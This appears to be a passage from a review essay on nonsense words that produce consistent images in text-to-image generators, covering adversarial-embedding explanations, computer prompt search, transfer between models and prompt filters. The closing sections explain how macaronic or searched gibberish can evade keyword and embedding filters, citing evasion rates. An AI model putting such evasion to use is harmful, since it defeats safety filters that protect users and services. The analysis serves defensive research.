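People's guesses about nonsense words match the generated images best for broad classes. A reader who takes "Valtorigiano" for an Italian town has seen many Italian names, and the encoder was trained on many too, so the generator's picture of an old town is no more surprising than the reader's guess.

Agreement about round and sharp words is weaker, and its causes may differ. Researchers still dispute why people connect "kiki" with corners. Proposed causes include mouth movements and the sounds that round and spiky objects make, but a text encoder doesn't speak or hear. If it learned the pattern from English spelling, it will agree with people only where that spelling matches human intuition, and the Japanese words with p show that a language doesn't have to match it.

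When a Greek letter replaces a Latin letter that looks the same, a reader sees an ordinary English sentence, but the encoder receives a token that it associates with Greece. The encoder therefore responds to patterns in the tokens rather than to how a word looks to a reader. The two usually match because most text uses one alphabet.

The bird string falls somewhere in between. Hilton thought that it might resemble a scientific name, so a reader could reasonably guess an animal or a plant. A simple way to test whether readers would guess a bird is to show the string to people who have not seen the pictures and ask them to choose from ten subjects, including several animals and plants. If most of them chose birds, DALL-E 2's response would be about as mysterious as the bouba-kiki effect. If their choices were spread over all the living things on the list, resemblance to a scientific name could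 explain why DALL-E 2 drew an animal, but something else, such as the tokens "apo" and "plo" or an accident of the embedding, would have to explain why that animal was a bird.

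## The view that these strings are adversarial examples

Daras and Dimakis conjectured that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produces birds because CLIP's text encoder gives the string an embedding close to that of "bird". The rest of DALL-E 2 would then receive similar numbers from both prompts and draw similar pictures. In their terms, the string is an adversarial example for the encoder.

The term "adversarial example" comes from research on image classifiers, where changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for people to notice can completely change the program's answer. Millière notes that a nonsense word is different because it isn't a small change to an ordinary prompt. He accepts the term "in a broader sense", for inputs crafted to look meaningless and harmless while producing a specific kind of picture. The bird string doesn't fully fit this broader sense either, because nobody crafted it.

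### What the conjecture predicts

Let E(s) be the embedding that the text encoder E computes for a string s. On this view, s can stand in for a concept c when

cos(E(s), E(c))

is high. Whether a score is high depends on what else scores as well. A similarity of 0.8 to "bird" would prove little if the string also scored 0.8 against "truck", or if most gibberish scored 0.8 against "bird". A proper measurement would therefore compare the string with a long list of nouns, and compare "bird" with a large batch of other nonsense words. The conjecture passes if "bird" comes near the top of the nouns and the string comes near the top of the batch.

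This explanation could be wrong even though the string produces birds. DALL-E 2's prior, which predicts an image embedding from the text embedding, may default to a few subjects when the text embedding is unlike any in its training data. If birds are one of those subjects, the string's embedding could be far from that of "bird" and still produce them. The prior would then be the cause, and the string would not be an adversarial example for CLIP.

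The text embedding seems to matter a great deal to what DALL-E 2 draws. Ramesh and colleagues skipped the prior and fed the text embedding straight to the decoder along with the caption, and the pictures were still reasonable. When they gave the decoder the caption without any CLIP embedding, the results were clearly worse.

But an embedding's similarity to a caption does not fully predict what the decoder will draw. In another test, Ramesh and colleagues used a picture of an apple with the word "iPod" on it. CLIP assigned a probability of 99.98% to the iPod label and 0.02% to the apple label, but the decoder, working from the same image embedding, drew apples and never an iPod. The embedding evidently still contained information about the apple that the comparison with captions did not reveal. Researchers would therefore also want to change the bird string's embedding, for example by removing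 the component it shares with "bird", and see whether the birds disappear.

Only OpenAI could make these measurements on DALL-E 2 itself, and nobody appears to have published them. Anyone can compute the two embeddings with the CLIP models that OpenAI released in 2021, but a string that lies near "bird" in one of those models may not lie near it in DALL-E 2's.

### Why such strings should exist

There are about 3 × 10³⁷ possible sequences of eight tokens, and CLIP's training covered almost none of them. Even if each of its 400 million captions had filled all 75 positions between the opening and closing markers, the captions would have contained at most 27 billion different eight-token sequences, fewer than one in 10²⁷ of the possible ones.

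Training also does little to separate the embeddings of gibberish from those of familiar concepts. It moves the embedding of a caption about trucks away from those of bird pictures, but it never does this for a string that appears in no caption. Nothing directly prevents such a string's embedding from lying among those for birds.

The huge number of strings does not by itself guarantee that any of them lands there, because the space of embeddings is also huge. If embeddings pointed in random directions in a space of d dimensions, the chance that one of them had a cosine similarity of at least t to "bird" would be about

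(1 − t²)^((d − 1)/2) / (t √(2πd)).

The embeddings of DALL-E 2's CLIP have 1,024 dimensions. With d = 1,024 and a threshold of t = 0.5, the chance that a given string is a substitute for "bird" is about 3 in 10⁶⁶, so even 3 × 10³⁷ strings would almost certainly include no substitutes. But Ramesh and colleagues found that 319 directions retained nearly all the information in the image embeddings. If the text embeddings are similar and d is effectively 319, the chance rises to about 6 in 10²², and the expected number of substitutes is about 2 × 10¹⁶.

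These figures are only illustrative, because real embeddings do not point in random directions, but they still show a weakness in the counting argument. At 6 in 10²², someone trying a billion random strings every second would wait about 50,000 years for the first substitute for "bird". If a substitute for any of 10,000 concepts counted, the wait would still be about five years. Daras and Dimakis, however, found their strings by hand. The counting argument may explain why a computer search can find such strings, but it does not explain why one appeared in a picture of two farmers.

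### Searching for prompts by computer

Daras and Dimakis suggested that someone with full access to CLIP could search for absurd prompts that produce a chosen picture. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) did something close to this with Stable Diffusion 2 in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, but for the practical purpose of turning a picture into a short prompt that would produce similar pictures.

Their target is therefore a picture x, and the program looks for the string s that minimises

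1 − cos(E(s), I(x)),

where I is CLIP's image encoder. It starts from random tokens and calculates how small changes to the prompt would affect the score. It then adjusts the prompt accordingly, in 3,000 steps, while ensuring that the result consists of real tokens. The search uses only CLIP and never runs the image generator, which would be much slower.

Most of the recovered prompts mixed real words with gibberish. The prompt for a picture of a campfire under the night sky included "milkyway" and "campfire". Wen and colleagues said that an emoji in another prompt represented both the trees in the picture and its colours. A prompt for a style of painting contained "watercolor" and "illustration", but also "fiberlilycamila".

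To test how well the prompts worked, Wen and colleagues took 100 pictures from each of four collections and generated new pictures from the recovered prompts. They then measured the similarity between the new pictures and the originals with a larger version of CLIP that had played no part in the search. They compared their method with CLIP Interrogator, a tool that writes an ordinary caption and adds keywords such as artists' names:

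| Kind of prompt | Tokens | Web images | Everyday photographs | Celebrity portraits | AI-generated paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-searched | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| Caption and keywords | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| Caption and keywords | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |

Eight tokens of partly unreadable text did almost as well as a description nearly ten times as long, and did better on portraits. The last row probably exaggerates the advantage, because CLIP Interrogator was not designed for eight-token prompts, and a caption cut to that length may lose its subject.

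Wen and colleagues also ran a version that matches Daras and Dimakis's conjecture more closely. In it, the program looks for a short prompt whose text embedding is similar to that of a longer prompt. Even three or four tokens could produce pictures very similar in concept to those from the original. The prompts found this way could also be combined. When Wen and colleagues joined the one for painted horses on a beach to the one for a sunset in a forest, Stable Diffusion merged the two scenes.

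These results show that a researcher can choose an embedding, search for a strange-looking prompt that comes close to it, and get the expected picture. They do not show that the prompt can be entirely meaningless. The objective does not favour gibberish over real words, so a search for a campfire prompt can keep the word "campfire" because it raises the score. A closer parallel to the bird string would be a search for "bird" that excludes every token found in the names of birds.

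### High similarity without the right picture

Wen and colleagues found that a prompt with a higher similarity score doesn't always give a better picture, so closeness in CLIP's space isn't all that matters. Longer prompts reached higher scores during the search, but the pictures stopped improving beyond about 16 tokens. Wen and colleagues describe this as overfitting, meaning that the extra tokens raise the score through quirks in how it is calculated that have little to do with the picture.

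They also tried "soft prompts", which can use any vectors as input, not just those of real tokens. This gives the search more freedom, but the soft prompts produced much worse pictures, with similarities of only 0.408 for web images and 0.420 for everyday photographs. This happened even though Stable Diffusion 2 uses the same text encoder as the CLIP model in the search.

Williams (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, compared several search methods and reached a similar conclusion. The methods found prompts with high CLIP similarity to the target picture, but captions from a good captioning program often produced pictures closer to it. Williams calls CLIP similarity a "poor proxy" for the relation between prompts and pictures. Researchers still search for prompts this way. For example, *TROPT* (2026) includes an experiment that recovers prompts of 5 to 20 tokens for Stable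 Diffusion 2.1.

Daras and Dimakis chose the bird string for its pictures, without knowing its embedding. If that embedding turned out to be unusually close to the embedding of "bird", it would be better evidence for their conjecture than the same score from a string that a program had selected for its score.

### Unreadable prompts in language models

Researchers have studied unreadable prompts more thoroughly in language models. Unlike those who studied the bird string, these researchers took the prompts apart to see which pieces mattered. Their evidence is indirect, since these models are not CLIP.

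Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took 100 ordinary instructions and had the language model Vicuna write 100 responses to each. A program then searched for another prompt that made those responses as probable as possible. To compare the original prompt p* with its substitute p, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average over responses d of

log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p).

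The divergence is zero when the two prompts make every response equally probable. For "Describe the star formation process.", the search found a garbled prompt containing "stars" and "efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, given only the responses, generated "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. With natural logarithms, these values mean that a typical response was about 80 times less probable under the garbled prompt than under the original, and about 12 million times less probable under the readable question.

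The search produced a prompt closer to the original than GPT-4's suggestion for 92% of the instructions when it started from that suggestion, but for only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. The readable starting point evidently helped, and many of the unreadable prompts kept important words. For example, the substitute for "Name two ways to aerate soil." contained "aerate soil".

The gibberish around such words apparently affects the response too. Melamed and colleagues tested this by replacing single tokens with a marker for an unknown word, which generally changed the responses to garbled prompts more than the responses to ordinary ones.

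Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, got a more mixed result from 208 searched prompts of ten tokens each. They could delete at least one token from 73% of the prompts without changing the model's output. In the shortened prompts, they tried replacing each token with each of 10,000 common ones, and for 76% of the tokens at least one replacement left the output unchanged. Some tokens could be swapped for hundreds of unrelated ones, while others had only a few working replacements, which tended to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

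The two results are compatible. An unknown-word marker may disturb a prompt more than an ordinary token does, and a prompt can need a filler token in some position without needing a particular one. Rakotonirina and colleagues also found that the prompts were less opaque than they looked. One prompt, which contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended in "they," made the model continue with "attack the body's own tissues." The researchers also read the prompts alongside the outputs and marked the tokens that seemed important, and these were harder to replace than the others.

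Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models could use information in an unreadable text. They started from ordinary sentences, shuffled the words and inserted exclamation marks. A program then changed tokens one by one to make it more probable that two language models would translate the result back into the original. Finally, Duan and colleagues gave the text to other models and asked ordinary questions about it. Some texts described invented things, so the models could not answer from memory. The others were simple arithmetic problems. These are the average scores of five models that had no part in the search:

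| Version of the text | Questions about invented things | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Unreadable version from the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |

The shuffled version still contains all the original words, and the models could answer about half the questions about invented things from it. The search made the text look stranger but easier for the models to use, so some of the added tokens probably helped convey how the words belonged together. But the searched texts kept many of the original words, and the models did much worse when Duan and colleagues excluded those words from the search.

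They also trained three models on 1,000 instructions in unreadable form, paired with ordinary answers. These models won between 47% and 52% of direct comparisons with models trained on readable instructions. However, the models may have learned mostly from the answers. On a separate set of tests, one of the three, Gemma-2-9B, scored 0.605 after either kind of training and 0.582 after training with no instructions.

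A string may have no fixed distance from a concept, because the surrounding words can move it closer or further away. Duan and colleagues compared a model's internal vectors for an unreadable text with those for the original, and the two became much more similar once the model had also received a related question. Similarly, the bug string's pictures changed from animals to grandmothers when Hilton added "cartoon". Daras and Dimakis's conjecture concerns the bird string by itself, so even a measurement that supported it would not show that the string keeps its position in a longer prompt.

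### How it relates to the other explanations

Unlike the fragment account, this view can apply to strings that contain no recognisable piece of a real word. Shane's "wltlttf" may produce consistent pictures because its embedding lies near those of some familiar captions, and the embedding of "Vicootes" may lie near that of "vegetables", whatever its spelling suggests. But the view doesn't explain why a string's embedding lies where it does. If researchers learned that the bird string's embedding was close to that of "bird", they could narrow the search for the cause to the text encoder, but they would still have to find out what in the string put it there.

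The other accounts offer answers to that question. If "apo" and "plo" occur mostly in the names of birds, they could move the whole string towards birds. A general resemblance to Latin species names could move it towards living things. In Bach's explanation, its exact position is an accident. All of these are compatible with a high similarity between the string and "bird", so the measurement that Daras and Dimakis lacked would not show which is right. In this broad form, their conjecture includes the other explanations rather than competing with them.

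The adversarial view would compete with the other explanations if "adversarial" meant that the strings work through patterns no person could recognise. Millière doubts this for the strings he composed, which he calls "not completely inscrutable" because someone who knows enough languages could work out what they are meant to produce. The prompts found by automated search also support his doubt, since real words keep appearing in them even though the programs could use any tokens. Strings without such clues may well exist, but the best-documented examples do contain them.

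If the encoder learned in training that "apo" often accompanies birds, it learned something true about captions, and it needs that association to handle "Apodidae" correctly. The word "adversarial" also implies a mistake, which better fits an accident in a part of the space that training never reached. This difference affects how easily developers can remove the effect. Training an encoder to resist small changes in a prompt, as in *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), might eliminate some accidents. It would be harder to stop "apo" from suggesting birds in a nonsense word while keeping that association in a scientific name.

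The bird string is more likely to depend on a learned association than on accident. People found it after trying relatively few strings, which would be very unlikely if the embeddings of nonsense words pointed in random directions. Either the string's spelling made the model more likely to draw birds, or the embeddings of nonsense words cluster around familiar concepts much more than chance would predict. Researchers could check the second possibility on any public CLIP model by embedding a million nonsense words and counting how many lie unusually close to a common noun.

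## Whether nonsense words work in other and newer generators

A simpler check is to type the same string into a different generator. If it produces the same concept there, the effect transfers. This needs no access to a model's internals, and it is useful because the explanations differ on when a string should transfer.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Where the string should produce the same concept |
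|---|---|
| Coincidence | Nowhere reliably, not even in new pictures from the same model |
| A private hidden vocabulary | Only in the model that developed it |
| Fragments of real words | In any model whose training text included the languages of the fragments |
| Look and sound of the string | In most models, but only for broad classes such as organisms or Italian towns |
| An accident of one text encoder | Only in models that share the encoder |

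If a DALL-E 2 string fails in another generator, we learn little, because we would expect it to fail whether it belonged to a private vocabulary or worked through an accident of the encoder. OpenAI never released DALL-E 2's weights, so outside developers could not build a second generator on its encoder. If the string works elsewhere, that is evidence against both explanations, but it could still be an adversarial example in the broad sense, since Duan and colleagues' unreadable texts also worked in models that were not used to find them.

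Stable Diffusion would allow a cleaner comparison because versions 1.4 and 1.5 use the same OpenAI text encoder, while version 2 uses a separately trained CLIP encoder with the same token list. A string that works in 1.4 and 1.5 but fails in 2 probably depends on a peculiarity of OpenAI's encoder. A string that works in all three probably depends on something both encoders learned from captions.

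### Macaronic words in DALL-E mini

Millière compared DALL-E 2 with DALL-E mini, a much smaller generator from 2021. Despite the name, the two have little in common. DALL-E mini does not use diffusion, its developers trained it on different data, and it splits text with the tokenizer of another language model, BART. Millière shows DALL-E mini's pictures for eight macaronic words, all of which had worked in DALL-E 2:

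| Nonsense word | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|
| insekafetti | Bugs | Bugs |
| falaiscoglieklippantilado | Cliffs | Cliffs |
| avflugzereo | Planes | Planes |
| educbildacion | Education | Education |
| maripofarterling | Butterflies | Butterflies |
| farpapmaripterling | Butterflies | Mushrooms |
| voiscellpajaraux | Birds | Houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | Lizards | Houses |

Five successes out of eight are hard to explain by luck. If a meaningless word had a 10% chance of producing the intended subject, which is probably too high for a subject like cliffs, five or more would succeed in about one of every 2,300 sets of eight words. Millière may have left out failures, since his paper includes at least five more macaronic words that worked in DALL-E 2 but gives no DALL-E mini results for them. Even if all five failed, the chance of at least five successes among thirteen words would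 be only about 1 in 150.

So the successful words probably don't depend on a quirk of DALL-E 2's encoder. The evidence that fragments from several languages give these words their meaning is weaker, because an English reader could guess what "educbildacion" and perhaps "insekafetti" mean. The words for cliffs and butterflies support the idea better than those two do.

The two butterfly words are a problem for the simplest version of the fragment view. "Farpapmaripterling" has pieces from four languages and "maripofarterling" from only three, so under this view the first should suggest butterflies more strongly, but only the second produced butterflies in DALL-E mini. BART's tokenizer may have split the first word badly, or the order of the pieces may matter.

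Millière suggests that the two strings that produced houses may have succeeded in another way, because both the strings and the architecture look French. "Voiscellpajaraux" does end like a French plural, but "eidelucertlagarzard" begins with part of a German word and does not look especially French. He also proposed this explanation after seeing the pictures, so it has the same weakness as the suggestion that the farmers were discussing birds.

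Words that resemble a broad class transferred more consistently. Mock-Latin names such as "ceralineus rabaventis" and "bogirus bogirae" evoked organisms in both generators, and "Woldenbüchel" and "Valtorigiano" produced the expected kinds of places. "Beaussoncour" gave a historic French town in DALL-E 2 but what looked like 17th-century French portraits in DALL-E mini, so only the association with France transferred. These results are roughly what the resemblance view predicts, although a broad class is also easier to match by chance.

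Millière contrasts his method with Daras and Dimakis's, which he describes as tailored to one model. He does not report trying "Apoploe vesrreaitais" in DALL-E mini, so the contrast is an assumption. His comparison shows that some composed strings transfer between models, but it does not show whether strings copied from garbled lettering do.

### Whether larger models are more susceptible

Some words worked in DALL-E 2 but not in DALL-E mini, and Millière writes that "the reverse does not seem to hold". He suggests that larger models trained on more data may respond more readily to macaronic words because they have learned stronger associations between word fragments and pictures. If so, the effect would grow as generators improve.

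The difference could easily come from how he chose the words. All eight had already worked in DALL-E 2, so he could only find a difference if some failed in DALL-E mini. He does not describe the reverse test, which would be to compose words for DALL-E mini, keep those that worked, and then try them in DALL-E 2.

The two generators also differ in many ways besides size, and Millière acknowledges that the causes are hard to separate. DALL-E mini may have learned fewer foreign words. If it could not draw a butterfly for the German "Schmetterling", a piece of that word would not produce one either. Testing the original foreign nouns would have shown whether this was the problem.

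*DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) reports a similar effect with only real words. Given the prompt "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site", DALL-E 2 drew both the bird called a crane and a construction crane, although the prompt never mentioned a crane. In preliminary tests, DALL-E mini did not do this. Stable Diffusion did it less often than DALL-E 2, particularly because it often did not follow the prompt at all.

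This fits the idea that a more capable generator picks up weaker associations. It also suggests that a small generator may fail on nonsense words for the same reason it fails on ordinary prompts. Rassin and colleagues left the effect of scale to future work. To isolate it, researchers would need generators that differ only in size, with the same training data and tokenizer.

### Consistent gibberish in Stable Diffusion

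In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) tested 354 strings on Stable Diffusion 1.5, generating 16 pictures for each. He built 200 of them from English letter clusters that tend to carry a meaning, such as "cr-" in "crash" and "-oid" in "android". The controls were 100 random pronounceable strings, 50 strings of consonants, and four words with known visual associations.

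To measure consistency, he used CLIP to find the most similar picture to each of the 5,664 pictures. A string's score is the share of its pictures whose closest match came from the same string:

| Kind of string | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Known words, such as "mushroom" | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Meaningful letter clusters | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Random but pronounceable | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Consonants only | 0.14 | 0 |

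If the string had no effect, a picture's closest match would come from the same string only about 0.3% of the time (15 of the other 5,663 pictures). Even the consonant strings averaged about fifty times that rate, but at least half of them scored zero, so the rest produced the whole effect. The string "wtxmtb" got a perfect score, which Fraser attributes to a coincidence in how the tokenizer splits it. These results fit Bach's idea that some gibberish happens to land in a stable place.

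The higher scores for meaningful clusters fit the fragment and resemblance views. Fraser argues that the sound patterns are responsible, and he presents three strings with perfect scores as new visual concepts: "crashax" produced off-road vehicles, "broomix" a cartoon character in the style of Asterix, and "snudgeoid" robots. But he disqualified "crashor" and "groomus" for containing the English words "crash" and "groom". By the same rule he should have rejected "crashax" for "crash" and "broomix" for "broom", and "snudgeoid" contains "nudge". The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of a string's sound from the effect of the real words inside it.

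Two of the random strings with perfect scores are real words. "Gopis" are the milkmaids in stories about the Hindu god Krishna, and "Coxen" appears in the name of an Australian parrot. An experimenter unaware of this would have counted them as nonsense words, and they might well transfer to other generators simply because those generators had learned them too.

Fraser did not test any other generator. He writes that the nonsense word "Crungus" produced a distinctive creature across several models and platforms in 2022, but he cites no source. "Crungus" was also one of his four known words, of which only "mushroom" got a perfect score.

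The evidence of transfer is better for the weak link between letters and shapes. Alper and Averbuch-Elor report that other types of model, including a generator built on a GAN (a design older than diffusion), gave results consistent with their main findings. They also found the link in a multilingual generator prompted in four diverse languages. The tendency towards round or sharp objects apparently doesn't depend on one image generator, though it is much weaker than the effect of a string that produces birds.

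### Midjourney's default images

A generator might also produce the same few stock pictures for many unfamiliar words. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, investigated this in Midjourney, a commercial generator whose internals are not public. They entered 130 short prompts, including altered words such as "tractoajrte", invented names, and Finnish and Tagalog nouns. Unrelated prompts often produced nearly the same picture, and the researchers identified ten recurring ones, which they call default images. One shows a woman with a bird on her head in place of a hat.

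On this account, a string can look meaningful because the tester has tried too few others. If so, many strings would produce the same subject within one generator, and that subject would change when a new version had different defaults. Midjourney 6.0 and 6.1 gave very similar pictures for the same prompts, while versions 5.1 and 5.2 gave more surreal ones with similar motifs.

Simonen and colleagues note that birds were especially common among the animals in the default images. If DALL-E 2 had a similar tendency, the string that produced birds would be less remarkable. But other gibberish in DALL-E 2 produced vegetables, snails and desserts, so the model did not produce birds for every nonsense prompt.

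The default images also depended heavily on the seed, the number that determines a picture's starting noise. The researchers had used a single seed throughout. With other seeds, the same prompt gave default images that shared only some motifs. The bird string was more consistent, since Hilton and others got birds from it in separate sessions.

To see whether default images occur in ordinary use, Simonen and colleagues collected 757,728 pictures from 189,432 short prompts that people had entered between 2022 and 2025. They used a program to search for groups of similar pictures with dissimilar prompts. It found 4,715 groups, which contained just under 5% of the pictures. That percentage depends on the thresholds they chose and does not apply to Midjourney's output as a whole.

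One of their experiments also shows how an ordinary sentence can make a nonsense word seem meaningful. They took a prompt for a woman with "a black raven on top of her head", replaced "raven" with "Greagoft", and showed 48 people the resulting picture alongside the original wording. Participants rated their satisfaction at 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.6 for a picture from a different, unaltered prompt. The rest of the sentence still specified something black on a woman's head, so the picture looked almost right without a word for the bird. This supports the earlier doubt about Daras and Dimakis's picture of birds eating bugs.

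### Text encoders from language models

Generators have changed considerably since 2022. Most of what can be said about how these changes affect nonsense words is inference from the designs.

Some newer generators use a language model as their text encoder. *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023), a review of AI-generated art, notes that several generators adopted T5-XXL, a large language model, to encode prompts. *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (2026) lists a more recent language model, Qwen3-1.7B, as the text encoder. Its settings allow 300 caption tokens, while early Stable Diffusion had 77 positions.

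A string that worked only through an accident of CLIP's embedding space should fail in a generator that doesn't use CLIP, and so should a string that a program selected for its similarity to a picture in CLIP. Such strings might keep part of their effect in generators that combine CLIP encoders with T5, such as Stable Diffusion 3.

The effect of word fragments should survive the change better. A language model can learn to associate "Apodidae" with birds from text alone, and the drawing network then learns which pictures go with the resulting embeddings. The effect of broader resemblance should survive for the same reason. Macaronic words might work better if the language model was trained on more foreign text than CLIP was. However, a larger language model may distinguish real words from similar-looking gibberish more sharply, which would weaken these effects. Tests are needed to show which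 tendency is stronger.

### Rewritten prompts

In some commercial systems, a language model rewrites the prompt before the image generator receives it. For example, when people used DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, ChatGPT wrote the prompt. Simonen and colleagues suggest that such rewriting already helps to hide or vary default images.

Macaronic words should keep working after a language model rewrites the prompt much better than strings that work by accident. Given "farpapmaripterling", a language model that knows the four source languages might write "a butterfly on a flower", and the generator would draw a butterfly without ever receiving the nonsense word. Given "wltlttf", the model has few clues to a meaning and might describe an abstract pattern. The string's position in an encoder's embedding space would then have no effect on the image.

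Results are hard to interpret when a language model rewrites prompts before they reach the generator. Suppose a string produces birds 90% of the time when it reaches the generator unchanged and 5% of the time when the language model replaces it. If the language model keeps the string in half of the prompts, birds will appear 47.5% of the time. A tester who cannot see the rewritten prompts might conclude that the string has a weak effect on the generator, when it has a strong effect that the rewriting often blocks.

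### Generators inside a conversation

Some newer conversational models generate images themselves and can ask what an unfamiliar word means, whereas DALL-E 2 had to draw something. The user can also define the word earlier in the conversation, and the model may then draw the right thing even if it learned no association for the word in training.

Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, tested a related ability in five models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They showed each model a picture with an invented name among four other captioned pictures, then asked it to name an altered version of that picture. The models used the invented names most often for entirely new objects and least often for familiar ones, such as a chair named "blomwich".

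The experiment shows that a model can pick up a nonsense word from a single example in the conversation, although it tested how models name pictures, not how they would draw a "blomwich". A test for associations from training would therefore need a new conversation for every prompt, with any memory of earlier ones switched off. Personalisation causes a similar problem, because the same string may produce different pictures for different users. Simonen and colleagues left Midjourney 7 out of their study for this reason.

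### Readable lettering and the DALL-E 3 trial

Daras and Dimakis's method copies nonsense words from garbled lettering in generated images, but current generators usually spell short texts correctly. If the farmers' subtitles come out in plain English, there is no gibberish to copy. The old strings may still work, however, and people can still enter "Apoploe vesrreaitais", compose macaronic words or search for strings by computer.

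The change in lettering was gradual. When DALL-E 3 was new, a writer repeated the farmers experiment in a short post on the blog of the database company Weaviate. The writer asked for two farmers talking about vegetables "with english subtitles" and still got gibberish. One of the strings, "cagama gur gerano", produced a fantasy creature when used as a prompt, and the writer concluded that the secret language works in DALL-E 3.

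This is weak anecdotal evidence, because the post reports only one string and gives no success rate or comparison with other gibberish. The result doesn't match the original prompt, which was about vegetables, and the writer evidently chose the meaning after seeing the picture. "Cagama gur gerano" also sounds like a name from a fantasy novel, so a language model that rewrote the prompt could easily have described a fantasy creature, even if DALL-E 3's text encoder attached no special meaning to the string.

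Anyone repeating the test on a current generator would also need to account for how similar its pictures are in general. *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a test of how generators depict abstract ideas, includes three pictures each for "marriage" and "freedom" from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Wedding rings and hearts recurred for marriage, and open arms or released birds for freedom, while other models depicted the same ideas differently. If GPT-Image-2's pictures are this similar for ordinary words, three similar pictures from a nonsense word would be weak evidence that the word has a meaning. The tester would also need to measure how often other nonsense words produce sets of similar pictures.

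## Whether nonsense words defeat prompt filters

Many image services check prompts before generating images. A filter meant to prevent pictures of birds would have to block the word "bird" and every nonsense word that produces one. Daras and Dimakis warned that gibberish might get past the filters of 2022, and Millière warned that macaronic words, which combine pieces of foreign words, might do so easily.

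Millière is much less worried about strings copied from garbled lettering, which he concludes are not "a particularly concerning risk" because they so seldom produce a chosen subject. He also considers names that merely resemble a class of words a smaller threat than macaronic ones.

Neither paper reports trying its strings on a filter. Later research on defences partly fills this gap, but most of it uses prompts found by computer search or written by people in ordinary words, so it is only indirect evidence about composed nonsense words.

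### Why a list of words misses a new one

A keyword filter blocks any prompt that contains a forbidden word. If "bird" is on its list, the filter blocks "a bird on a fence". A nonsense word is not on the list, so a prompt that uses one in place of "bird" passes, even if the generator draws a bird from it.

The service could block each nonsense word once someone discovers it, but Millière's paper alone contains three for birds, and people can compose more. Blocking the pieces of these words wouldn't work either, because many also occur in harmless words. Some filters match a listed word anywhere inside a longer one, so listing "bird" blocks "songbird" but also "ladybird", which is an insect. DALL-E 2's refusal to draw a tug-of-war was probably a similar mistake. This matching helps against mock-Latin names built around English words, which Millière expects to be easier to filter, but not against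 words that contain only parts of listed words.

The most direct evidence comes from *MacPrompt* (2026), in which every macaronic prompt tested got past a word-list filter and high proportions got past the other filters.

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, measured how much less a blocklist catches when the wording changes. A language model wrote thousands of prompts about 578 forbidden concepts, and a harmless version of each prompt with only the concept removed. If birds were forbidden, "a bird on a fence" might become "a cat on a fence". The researchers then replaced the concept's name with a synonym, or with text found by a program that searched for wording the encoder would give nearly the same embedding as the original prompt.

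Half the prompts in each test were harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The list classified 80.5% of prompts correctly when the forbidden ones named the concept, 54.9% when they used synonyms and 58.7% when they used the searched text. The harmless prompts were the same each time, so accuracy fell only because the list missed more forbidden prompts. With the searched text, overall accuracy was 21.8 percentage points lower than when prompts named the concept, so the share of forbidden prompts caught was about 44 percentage points lower.

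With 145 other concepts, the list's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 49.4%. At 49.4%, the list blocked a slightly larger share of the harmless prompts than of the forbidden prompts with searched text.

### Refusing words that are not in a dictionary

Millière suggests the more radical defence of rejecting any prompt that contains a word outside a comprehensive multilingual vocabulary. This would stop nearly all nonsense words, regardless of why they work, and looking up each word would take almost no computation.

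A filter that rejects words outside a fixed vocabulary would also reject proper names and typing errors, as Millière points out. He gives no error rate, but if we assume that each word in a harmless prompt has a 1% chance of being a name or misspelling outside the vocabulary, a ten-word prompt has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ chance of rejection, or about 9.6%. The rate per word would be far higher for someone illustrating a fantasy novel.

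A larger vocabulary would reduce these mistakes, but it would also contain more rare words that happen to look like gibberish. Dialect spellings may also be missing from dictionaries. *Not Safe for All* (2026) audits image generators' safety systems with pairs of prompts, one in standard English and one in dialect. A service could ask the user to confirm or explain an unknown word instead of rejecting it, but someone would still have to decide which explanations to accept.

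### Filters that compare embeddings

An embedding filter blocks a prompt whose embedding lies close to that of a forbidden concept. The prompt doesn't have to contain any particular word. The scores below are invented to show how a filter for "bird" might work with a threshold of 0.70:

| Prompt | Cosine similarity to "bird" | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A sparrow on a branch | 0.84 | Blocked |
| Two chicks in a robin's nest | 0.78 | Blocked |
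| A nonsense word that produces birds | 0.74 | Blocked |
| A kite over a beach | 0.66 | Allowed |
| A truck in a car park | 0.31 | Allowed |

None of these prompts contains "bird", so a list with only that word would allow them all. The embedding filter stops the first three.

The filter is useful only if forbidden prompts score higher than harmless ones by a reasonable margin. If the nonsense word had scored 0.64, the service would have had to lower the threshold below 0.64 to catch it, which would also have blocked the kite.

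### When the filter and the generator share an encoder

The best argument for embedding filters is that the generator also works from embeddings. If the filter uses the generator's own text encoder, both receive the same embedding for a given string. A string that makes the generator draw a bird should then have an embedding near that of "bird". Changing the string until its embedding is far from "bird" should get it past the filter, but it should also stop the generator from drawing birds.

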